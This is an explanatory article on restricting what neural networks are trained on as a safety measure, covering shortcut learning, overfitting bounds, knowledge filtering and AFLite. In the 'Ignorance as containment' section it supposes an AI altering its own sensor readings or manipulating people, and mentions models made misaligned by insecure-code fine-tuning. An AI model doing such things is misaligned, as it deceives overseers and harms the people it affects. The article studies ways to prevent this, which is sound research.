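# Restricting what a neural network is trained on as a safety measure: filtered data, reconstructed data and the cost in accuracy

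## Shortcuts, overfitting and the ways to restrict training data

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers from examples, so what the network can do depends heavily on which examples it receives. Developers can restrict the training data by leaving examples out, covering parts of them, or replacing them with rebuilt versions that carry less detail. As a safety measure, this has two main uses. It can stop a network from relying on a misleading cue, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, and it can keep a language model from learning about a dangerous subject, such as how to make biological weapons. In both cases, discarding information may also make the network less accurate.

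### Training and testing

Take a network that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of sheep. Each training example is a pair, an image x and its correct label y. The network, with parameters θ, turns the image into a prediction f(x; θ), and a loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Training changes θ in many small steps so as to shrink the average loss over all N examples:

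(1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Training a network to minimise its average error on labelled images is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula includes the images and their labels but not the reasons the labels are correct, so any rule that produces the right answers on the training examples satisfies it.

To test whether the rule works beyond the training examples, developers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and keep the rest for testing. This held-out test set is new to the network, but its images come from the same cameras, places and habits of collection as the training set. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Out-of-distribution data, such as scans from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set, come from different conditions. A network in real use often receives out-of-distribution data, which a random split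 of the original collection cannot provide.

### Two ways to learn the wrong thing

A network overfits when it learns details specific to its training examples and so performs worse on new examples of the same kind. In the extreme case, it works like a lookup table, with a stored answer for every training image and none for any other. Testing on held-out data reveals overfitting, because accuracy is higher on the training data than on the held-out data. *Bone Fracture Detection Using Deep Supervised Learning from Radiological Images* describes a wrist-fracture detector, trained on about 1,389 radiographs, that showed this gap, probably because of overfitting.

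A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where developers intend to use the network. A held-out test can miss it completely. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term for several failures that researchers had described separately, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face). They demonstrated the problem by training a small network on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the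 same arrangement but no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes, which showed that it had learned position.

Testing on more held-out pictures with the old arrangement would not have revealed this, since position and shape agree in every one of them. The training had not gone wrong in any technical sense either. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that position and shape were both valid solutions to the problem as set, and that the preference for shape is a human one.

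Networks can also take shortcuts with photographs. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, then detecting grass is a good way to find cows, and Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks failed to recognize cows in unexpected places such as a beach. A network may also label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an April 2026 conference paper by Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, gives a medical example. A model for finding bone fractures in CT scans used the presence of a safety blanket as evidence of a fracture, because the hospital gave these blankets to inpatients. The paper names no study as the source of this example, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it.

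Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network to detect fractures on 17,587 hip radiographs. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fracture above a randomly chosen intact hip, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.78 on the ordinary held-out test. They then built test sets in which the patients without a fracture resembled the patients with one. Matching for age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). When they also matched for body mass index, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as the scanner lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A random test set of about the same size still gave 0.77, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop. The network had evidently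 been predicting fractures from the patient's circumstances, many of which leave traces in the image. For example, a network could identify the scanner model from the same radiographs with an AUC of 1.00.

The result does not hold for every fracture detector. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of check on another team's hip-fracture model, with fewer variables to match on, and its AUC stayed at 0.99.

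### Where shortcuts come from

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), gives a more formal definition. Input features are relevant if the task ought to be solved through them. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the survey's running example, a model must sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is spurious because the aim is to recognise the bird, but the images alone don't establish that aim. If the developer wanted to classify by habitat instead, the background would be relevant and the bird's features spurious.

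Steinmann and colleagues also separate shortcuts by origin. Some are world-induced. Waterbirds spend more time on water, for example, so a representative sample of photographs will reflect that. Others are sampling-induced, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better data collection could have prevented the signature shortcut, but a developer who wants a classifier to ignore water has to alter data that represents the world accurately.

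Most datasets contain both relevant and spurious features, yet training often settles on the spurious ones. Steinmann and colleagues explain that training tends to pick up whichever pattern is easier to learn, and that a spurious feature may also be less noisy than the relevant one. Very large networks can also use a spurious feature as a shortcut for most examples and overfit by memorising the few that contradict it, and so reach a low training loss without learning the relevant features well.

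Collecting more data seldom helps, according to Geirhos and colleagues, because the additional examples usually contain the same bias. Repairing the network after training is also difficult. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that the reliance on misleading cues in vision models was spread over the whole network, so there is no single faulty layer to replace. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and the late layers by losing the relevant one. Changing the data before training avoids this problem, but it requires knowing what to change.

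### Dropping, hiding and rebuilding

Suppose that one hospital marks its scans and that most of the marked scans show healthy patients. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, recreated this situation with X-rays of 1,000 healthy knees and 1,000 with moderate arthritis. They added a hospital tag to 500 of the healthy images and 25 of the arthritic ones. A network that answered "healthy" whenever it detected a tag would classify 500 of those 525 images correctly.

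The test set contained equal numbers of healthy and arthritic knees, with and without the tag. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 76.5% of the images correctly on average, but only 37.3% of the arthritic knees with a tag. This second figure, which the average doesn't show, is the worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the network classifies least accurately.

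The simplest remedy is to drop examples. A developer could discard all 525 tagged images, so that the network cannot learn to associate the tag with a label. But this would also remove half of the healthy knees, and nothing in training would determine how the network treats a tagged scan it encounters later. Another method keeps all four combinations of label and tag and cuts each to the size of the smallest. Here that leaves 25 images of each, or 100 out of 2,000. When Kuhn and colleagues tested this method, worst-group accuracy rose to 47.7%, but average accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, probably because so much data was lost. On photographs of cartons with Chinese watermarks, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 80.3% while barely reducing the average, so the loss of accuracy from dropping examples varies considerably between datasets.

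A developer can also hide part of each example, here by covering the tag and leaving the knee visible, which keeps all 2,000 images in use. The method Kuhn and colleagues propose is similar. It divides an image into small patches, finds those that resemble the tag and deletes them from the input. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.7% and average accuracy to 81.0%. However, they deleted the patches from the input of an already trained network and retrained only its last layer. Without any retraining, worst-group accuracy was already 80.0%. The results show how much harm the tag was doing, but not what a network would learn if it were trained from the start on images without the tag. In a study of labels on radiographs, described in Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, covering the labels significantly improved the model's performance and moved its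 attention towards the bones.

Hiding information fails when the same information appears elsewhere in the example. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool developed by Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, because the model could infer gender from other entries, such as the name of a women's college. Kuhn and colleagues had a related problem with celebrity portraits, where their method picked out clothing colour, jewellery and neckties instead of gender, the cue they were looking for.

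The third operation is to rebuild the example. A second model compresses each scan into a much shorter description, such as a list of numbers or a caption, then produces a new scan from that description alone. The network trains on the new scans. If the description is too short to include the tag, the rebuilt image will lack it. Unlike covering the tag by hand, this doesn't require anyone to identify it first, but removal is not guaranteed. A bold white letter may well survive compression better than the narrow gap between the bones on which the diagnosis depends. Ahsan and colleagues also warn that editing medical images can introduce new artefacts, and an artefact that appears more often with one label than the other is itself a shortcut.

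All of these methods have counterparts in medical imaging. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists resampling, manual curation, masking and the synthesis of new samples among the methods that act on the data. Its benchmark used a milder data method that repeats examples with rare combinations of label and cue and discards nothing. The best models combined this method with a change to the training objective that separates signs of disease from signs of the confounding variable. Rebalancing the data alone gave weaker protection.

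### The same operations on text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each token from those before it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and uses general text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make it answer questions politely or to specialise it in law.

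Text contains shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues cite BERT, an early language model, which could pick the correct argument in a reasoning test more often than chance by detecting the word "not". For language models, however, developers often restrict the data because of its subject. A content filter scores training text for unwanted subject matter and removes what scores above a threshold, usually whole documents. A developer can also hide single tokens within a document, or have another model rewrite the document without the unwanted part.

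### Two aims, two tests

People remove a shortcut to make the network do its task better in real conditions, so the right test uses data in which the cue is absent or misleading, as with the tagged arthritic knees. A high score on that test means success. The score on ordinary held-out data may fall, which isn't necessarily a bad sign, because part of the earlier score came from the cue.

Keeping a model ignorant of a subject is different from preventing shortcuts or overfitting, because the unwanted text may be accurate and the model may learn from it correctly. The subject the model should not know is the withheld domain. Everything it should still know, including closely related subjects, is the retained domain. The restriction succeeds if the model scores close to guessing in the withheld domain and its score in the retained domain is unchanged. A model that fails questions about dangerous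 viruses because it has lost most of biology meets only the first condition. Testers also have reason not to write and circulate questions about the hazardous material itself, so they often test proxy knowledge, which is harmless but tends to go together with the hazardous kind.

Somebody could still fine-tune a model that scores low on such questions to restore the missing knowledge. The evaluation therefore also needs to measure tamper resistance, the amount of further training a model withstands before it regains the capability. A knee classifier hardly needs this test, since nobody gains by teaching it to use the hospital tag again, but some people may make the effort to restore dangerous knowledge.

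## Why a network given less information may be safer

Limiting what a network can take from its training examples should limit overfitting. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turned this idea into a theorem about how much information the network takes from those examples. The arguments about misleading cues and dangerous knowledge depend instead on what the information is about.

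### A limit on overfitting

The theorem concerns the generalisation gap, which is a network's expected loss on new examples minus its average loss on the training examples. Xu and Raginsky proved that, averaged over all the training sets a developer might happen to collect, the size of this gap obeys

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(S;W) / n)

Here S is the training set, n is the number of examples in it, and W is the set of parameters that training produces. I(S;W) is the mutual information between S and W, or how much someone can learn about the training set from the parameters. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It would be zero if training ignored the data and very large for a lookup table. The symbol σ limits how widely the loss varies between examples. (Formally, the loss must be σ-subgaussian, so extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard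 deviation σ.) For any loss between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is large enough.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the parameters hold 200 nats of information about 10,000 training examples. Then the average error on new examples can exceed the average training error by at most √(2 × 0.25 × 200 / 10,000) = 0.1. If the network gets 3% of its training examples wrong on average, its average error on new examples is at most 13%. Halving the bound to 0.05 means cutting the information to a quarter, 50 nats, because the bound grows with the square root of the information.

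In a smaller case, a developer uses the 10,000 examples only to choose the best of 1,000 ready-made networks. The choice can carry at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, nats of information about the examples, so the bound is about 0.02. The developer has little room to overfit because the data can affect only which of the 1,000 networks is chosen.

The proof compares the real case with an imaginary one in which the parameters are independent of the training set. In the imaginary case, the training examples are equivalent to unseen ones, so the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is zero. Mutual information measures how much the real case differs from the imaginary one, and the condition on σ limits how much that difference can change the average loss.

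Restricting the data enters through a second result, the data-processing inequality. Let S̃ be a reduced copy of S, and let training use only S̃. Nothing that happens after the reduction can restore information about S, so

I(S;W) ≤ min{ I(S;S̃), I(S̃;W) }

Xu and Raginsky mention adding noise to the data and erasing some of the examples as ways to lower I(S;W). The first term inside the brackets is the useful one for a developer because it depends only on the reduction. The network cannot memorise a detail that the reduced copy lacks, however large it is and however long it trains.

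The second term and I(S;W) itself are much harder to find. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) notes that bounds of this kind become infinite or trivial when training is deterministic, and that they count information stored in parameters the network never uses. According to *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024), each sample of W requires a complete training run, and estimates from finite data face serious statistical limits once the true value reaches hundreds of bits. The example falls in that range, since 200 nats is about 289 bits.

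A cap on I(S;W) that can be calculated without measuring the network is far too loose for realistic data, despite its convenience. Suppose an extreme reduction deletes every scan and keeps only the label, healthy or ill, with both equally common. Each label carries 0.69 nats, so the cap is about 6,900 nats for 10,000 examples, and the bound on the gap is 0.59. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the reduced copy could share only 0.02 nats per example with the original. Any rebuilt image or caption worth training on shares far more than that. Dropping examples also lowers n, so if the network stores the same 200 nats from 5,000 examples instead of 10,000, the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

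Tighter bounds may not eliminate the gap completely. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) constructs a learning problem in which even tighter versions of the bound fail because their information terms reach the largest possible value. The theorem supports the claim that removing detail can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't show how much a particular reduction will help.

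It also leaves out three things that matter for safety. The first is the error, which is the training loss plus the gap. A network that calls every patient healthy has an expected gap of zero but is useless. Xu and Raginsky point out that a learning method generally cannot minimize both the training loss and the gap at once.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee good results on original inputs. Training on a reduced copy of the data lowers the loss on reduced inputs, so if the gap between training and test loss is small, the network should do well on new inputs reduced in the same way. But if a hospital gives it original scans, the theorem guarantees only that the network will do about as well on new scans as on the originals of the training scans. It may do badly on both, because training never lowered the loss on either.

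Finally, the theorem assumes that new examples come from the same conditions as the training examples. In the stars-and-moons experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the held-out examples met that assumption, and the network learned a rule based on position, which takes little information to store. The bound can therefore be small even when the network relies entirely on a shortcut.

### One reliable cue and many weak ones

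A case simple enough to calculate can show why hiding a cue might help under changed conditions, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) provides one. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of each input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so any one of them alone is almost useless for predicting y.

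Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each one alone has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is right only 95% of the time if p = 0.95. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it will favour the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a standard type of linear classifier, which is more than 99% accurate under slightly stronger conditions on η and p.

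If an adversary can change every feature by up to ε, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the worst such change. At ε = 2η, here 0.06, the adversary can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign.

The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If the accuracy on ordinary inputs is at least 1 − δ, then the robust accuracy is at most

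p / (1 − p) · δ

provided that the adversary can change each feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs where the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree. In ordinary data, these are the 5% of inputs where the reliable feature is wrong. A classifier with a 1% overall error rate must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. The attack makes the weak features wrong, so the 95% of inputs whose reliable feature is right now look exactly like those disagreements. The classifier follows the reliable feature in at most a fifth of them, so it classifies at most 19% of inputs correctly (a fifth of 95%).

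A classifier that sees only the reliable feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack, provided the attacker's changes are smaller than 1. Hiding 10,000 informative features lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs by nearly 5 percentage points but makes it far safer. More training data would not have achieved this, because the conflict between accuracy and safety is a property of the inputs.

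The argument depends on how much the adversary can change each feature. If the adversary in this example could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still have mean 0.02y, two standard deviations from zero. A classifier using them would have 99.9% ordinary accuracy and 97.7% robust accuracy, both higher than the restricted classifier's. Hiding the weak features would then reduce ordinary accuracy without improving robustness.

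Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea with a linear classifier trained to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The adversary could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white. Ordinary training gave about 15% accuracy on test images the adversary had changed. Adversarial training, which searches at each step for the most damaging permitted change and trains on the changed image, raised this to about 75%. Ordinary training on only the few pixels most strongly correlated with the label made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did.

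Photographs have no such short list of reliable pixels, and Tsipras and colleagues used adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 57.8% against changes of 4/255 of the brightness range, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.5%. But with few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. When data are scarce, discouraging reliance on fragile detail seems to improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy, since the same detail is also easy to overfit.

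The model's weak features are only slightly correlated with the label, so a developer can find them by measuring correlations and hiding everything below a threshold. This may not work for shortcuts such as hospital tags, which usually correlate strongly with the label. In the knee X-rays of Kuhn and colleagues, the tag strongly predicted a healthy knee, so a threshold might well keep it and discard subtle signs of arthritis. The calculation shows that hiding cues can make a classifier safer, but the developer still needs some way to tell the safe cues from the unsafe ones.

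### Ignorance as containment

The third argument concerns systems that can reason about many subjects. *Censoring out-of-domain representations* (LaVictoire, 2017) describes an idea from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. A developer who gives such a system a narrow task cannot be sure that its solution will stay within that task. If told to change an object, the system might instead alter its own sensor readings or influence the people around it. Forbidding actions outside the task is difficult when nobody can define the task's boundary exactly. LaVictoire suggests limiting what the system knows outside the task, because a system without a good model of human psychology is poorly equipped to manipulate people.

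*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), contains an earlier form of this idea. According to FHI's summary, Drexler separates the capacity to learn from knowledge of particular domains, then controls which specialised knowledge each problem-solver receives and keeps. This is close to filtering training data. LaVictoire's proposal acts at a later stage, on the network's internal representation (the numbers it computes from its input on the way to an answer).

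The technique comes from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, which proposed it for more ordinary uses, such as meeting a legal requirement that decisions must not favour a particular group. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the sensitive fact from the main network's representation. Training also sends the adversary's error signal back into the main network with the sign reversed, which changes the main network to make the prediction harder. The main network continues to train on its own task at the same time. If the adversary eventually does no better than guessing, the representation contains little information about the sensitive fact that the adversary can use.

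Erasing everything outside the task would probably ruin performance, so LaVictoire adds a baseline, a simple model of the outside world that developers already know to be safe. Training removes only the outside information that goes beyond this baseline. Suppose a basic language model can predict 30% of the words in conversations between people, and an adversary reading the representation of a game-playing network can predict 45%. Training would push the adversary's score down towards 30%, but no lower.

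LaVictoire gives three examples of systems with restricted knowledge. The first plays text-based games without understanding people any better than a simple baseline model does. The second chooses posts for a social network's newsfeed, also without learning psychology beyond a simple model. The third does engineering or chemistry inside a closed box and learns almost nothing about the world outside, including its own hardware. The newsfeed example is the least plausible. The system improves by predicting how people react to posts, which is a form of psychology, so the censor would have to remove some of the knowledge that the task requires.

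LaVictoire offered the proposal as an undeveloped idea, without an experiment, and the replies raise serious objections. One is that the adversary needs a specific definition of the forbidden subject. Without one, training will find the best solution that this adversary fails to detect. Censoring a list of named facts looks feasible, but nobody in the discussion had a good way to censor everything outside a domain. One reply suggested censoring all knowledge and then exempting the permitted domain, but that domain must still be defined, and the examples that define it may imply a scope that is too wide or too narrow.

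According to another reply, the method probably wouldn't hold for extremely capable systems, because it makes learning about the outside world less rewarding but not impossible. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns of a related weakness in fairness work, where censoring against a weak adversary may leave information that a stronger one can recover. A low score for one adversary is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

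More recent work has had some success with narrower targets. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) found directions in language models' internal representations that correspond to an unwanted concept, and removed those directions during fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned this way to write insecure code were less likely to become misaligned more generally. The method also made models less sensitive to misleading cues, even when every fine-tuning example contained the cue and dropping examples therefore could not have helped. Because the method leaves the training data unchanged, it supports targeted removal in general more than data filtering. It also requires someone to identify the concept first.

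### Why compressing everything is not enough

It would be convenient to avoid identifying anything. A developer might instead compress the representation as a whole and hope that irrelevant details are the first to go. The usual formal statement of this idea is the information bottleneck, which looks for a representation Z of the input X that minimises

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y)

where Y is the label. The first term penalises everything the representation retains about the input, and the second rewards what it retains about the label. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. A high β keeps almost anything that helps to predict the label, while a low one discards even useful information to save space.

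The bottleneck objective has no term for whether a cue is legitimate. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, using a training set in which every even digit had a small white patch in one corner. A representation that records only whether the patch is present contains about 0.69 nats about the image and 0.69 nats about the label, which is all there is to know about the label. A representation that records only whether the digit's shape is even has the same values. The objective therefore gives both the same score, though only the second will work on images without patches.

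In practice the patch was easier to learn. Adnan and colleagues tracked an upper bound on I(X;Z) during training. It rose at first, then fell sharply as the network began to rely on the patch. Loss on clean test images began to increase at about the same time. They put the patch on between 50% and 100% of the even digits, and the final value of I(X;Z) was lower when more of those digits had it. They saw a similar pattern in celebrity portraits in which all the men had black hair and all the women had blonde hair. I(X;Z) settled at a lower level in training on these portraits than it did without the link between hair colour and sex, where it kept rising throughout training.

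So compression accompanied the shortcut, the reverse of what a developer would hope. The evidence is limited because this was a short workshop paper and its estimates apply to idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. The experiments also varied the shortcut and measured the compression, rather than forcing a network to compress and then counting its shortcuts, so they don't show that compression causes shortcut learning. Even so, they show that a low I(X;Z) doesn't mean a representation is safe.

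Researchers also disagree about whether compression explains good performance on ordinary test data, a dispute recounted in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (Schneider and Prabhushankar, 2024). An influential account from 2017 held that networks first fit their data and then compress it, and that the compression helps them generalise. Later work found that networks can generalise without it. Mutual information is difficult to estimate, so Schneider and Prabhushankar instead trained a decoder to rebuild the input from a network's later layers. The rebuilt images improved early in training and then got worse, while accuracy on the original task continued to rise. When they reused the network for a different task, such as finding the dominant colour in a photograph, it did best at roughly the stage when the decoder rebuilt the images most accurately. The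 network later lost details that were irrelevant to its original task but useful for the new one.

Which information a restriction removes matters more than how much. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, hiding the 10,000 weak features leaves a classifier that is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Hiding only the single reliable feature leaves a much more dangerous classifier, which is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary inputs but almost never right under attack. A developer who cannot say which cue or subject is unwanted therefore has little reason to expect a smaller dataset to be safer.

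## Removing examples and parts of images that give the answer away

Developers often don't know which cues in their data are misleading, so several methods look for examples whose labels are easy to predict. If a very simple model can predict an example's label, the example may well contain a misleading cue, so the developer drops it, lowers its influence on training or alters the part that made it easy. This inference is wrong when an example is easy because the real evidence in it is obvious.

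### Dropping the most predictable examples

The filtering procedure AFLite removes whole examples. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of commonsense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested it on several larger datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). Their main test used SNLI, a collection of 550,000 sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences left clues to the answer in their choice of words, so a model that saw only the second sentence still chose the right answer 72.0% of the time.

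On SNLI, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model (here RoBERTa) on a random tenth of the pairs and set that tenth aside for good. Use the model to turn every other pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Pick 50,000 of the remaining pairs at random, train a simple linear classifier on their embeddings, and let it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
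3. Give each pair a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the splits that left the pair out of training.
4. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
5. Return to step 2 with the pairs that remain. Stop when fewer than 10,000 pairs reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

In the first round, each pair receives about 58 predictions. If 55 of them are correct, its score is 0.95 and it will probably be removed. Only predictions for left-out pairs count, because a classifier might have memorised the pairs it trained on. Repeating the training and removal makes the remaining dataset harder for RoBERTa. It scored 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues used a single model and removed everything in one pass, but 62.6% on a dataset of the same size from the full procedure.

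RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% under the strictest filter, which kept 92,000 pairs. Training on a random 92,000 pairs gave 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. The model that saw only second sentences fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. But AFLite filters the test pairs as well as the training pairs, so the lower scores reflect a harder test and don't show that the models got worse. Part of RoBERTa's drop also comes from using its own embeddings to choose which pairs to remove. When the embeddings came from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the remaining pairs.

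Out-of-distribution tests are better evidence about the model itself. For these, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 pairs, and compared this subset with the full dataset and with a random sample of the same size. One of the tests, HANS, detects models that assume one sentence follows from another because it reuses the same words. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge".

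| Test (accuracy, %) | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, second sentence reuses words of the first | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, second sentence is a run of words from the first | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, second sentence is a complete phrase from the first | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Sentences with typing errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

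Removing two-thirds of the data improved all three HANS scores and had little effect on the others. The last HANS score had a standard deviation of 15 points across training runs. The HANS scores cover only pairs in which the second sentence does not follow, so a model could score higher just by answering "follows" less often. Filtering also raised accuracy in all three rounds of another test, Adversarial NLI, by 0.8 to 6.6 points, after the models received some further training for it.

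The results for photographs were worse. Le Bras and colleagues cut ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, to 40% of its size and tested a strong classifier on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual and difficult images. Training on the filtered photographs gave 10.4% accuracy, slightly better than the 8.5% from a random sample of the same size, but training on all the photographs gave 20.6%. One likely reason the text results were better is that RoBERTa had learned a great deal from general text before it saw any sentence pairs, whereas the image classifier had to learn everything from the photographs that remained.

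AFLite also removes easy examples that contain no shortcut. It discarded a pair in which the first sentence describes a little girl with a hat and the second says the girl is wearing a hat. That pair is correctly labelled and teaches what the task requires. AFLite kept a pair labelled "neither" in which the first sentence describes an older man speaking at a podium and the second describes a man giving a speech. Many readers would say that the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier may get a pair wrong because the pair is hard or because its label is doubtful, and the predictability score doesn't distinguish between the two. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original pairs to 77.8% on the strictly filtered ones, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that losing genuinely easy examples may be a limitation of the method.

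### Giving easy examples less weight

Instead of deleting easy examples, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, reduced their influence. The "prior" in the title is the assumption that a hard problem is unlikely to have a very simple solution that works in all conditions. They first train a network too small to learn much beyond superficial patterns, with one layer of four 3-by-3 filters followed by a classification layer. Each training image x with label y then receives the weight

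w = 1 − p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. When the large network trains, its loss on each image is multiplied by w. An image that the small network classifies correctly with 98% confidence has a weight of 0.02, while one at 55% has a weight of 0.45 and so counts more than 22 times as much.

Besides weakening the shortcut, the weights can increase the relative influence of examples that contradict it. In the knee X-rays of Kuhn and colleagues, a small network that had learned to rely on the hospital tag would be confidently right about the 500 tagged healthy knees and confidently wrong about the 25 tagged arthritic ones. Those 500 would then get almost no weight in training, while the 25 would get nearly full weight.

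Dagaev and colleagues tested the method on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They added a marker to a random 30% of the training images in each class. The marker was either a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint pattern of noise over the whole image. After ordinary training, the large network did very well on test images with the usual marker and poorly on images with the other class's marker. After weighted training, it did about equally well on both and on images with no marker, though it was slightly less accurate on images with the usual marker than after ordinary training.

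The method worked because the first network was small. A simple classifier could use the weights that the small network assigned to images to tell marked images from unmarked ones about 91% of the time. With weights from a full-size network, accuracy fell to 70%, the same as calling every image unmarked. A full-size network learns the ordinary images too, so its weights reduce the influence of all images alike. A small network has the same problem when the task is easy. The benefit was smaller for pairs such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network could already use real differences between the classes. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees a suitable size.

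Down-weighting also needs enough examples without the shortcut. In each training step, the method divides each image's weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose all 256 images in a batch carry a marker and each has a weight of 0.02. After the division, each counts for 1/256 of the loss, as in ordinary training. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) also warns that the method may fail when many images contain shortcuts, though it does not compare that method directly with its own.

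Even then, the small network can help detect a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues trained both networks on handwritten digits whose colour hinted at the answer. The small one reached 97.0% accuracy and the large one 99.9%, a much narrower gap than when they were trained on ordinary digits, where they scored 90.8% and 99.6%. After training on the coloured digits, the large network scored only 38.4% on ordinary ones. A narrow gap is a reason to look for a shortcut, but an easy task would also produce a narrow gap.

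### Removing repeated text

Text collections can also give answers away by repeating passages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Each copy adds to the training loss, so a model gains more by memorising such a sentence than one that occurs once. The paper also reports that over 4% of the validation text in standard datasets overlapped with the training text. A model can do well on these passages from memory, so validation results overestimate how well it handles new ones.

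Lee and colleagues removed duplicates in two ways: one deletes documents that are nearly identical to others, and the other deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, even in documents that otherwise differ. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the original C4 dataset and on each deduplicated version, going through the data twice, and counted how often each model reproduced 50 tokens of training text exactly. When generating text without a prompt, the models trained on deduplicated data did so about a tenth as often. They also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Deduplication does so little harm to accuracy because a second copy of a passage adds almost no information.

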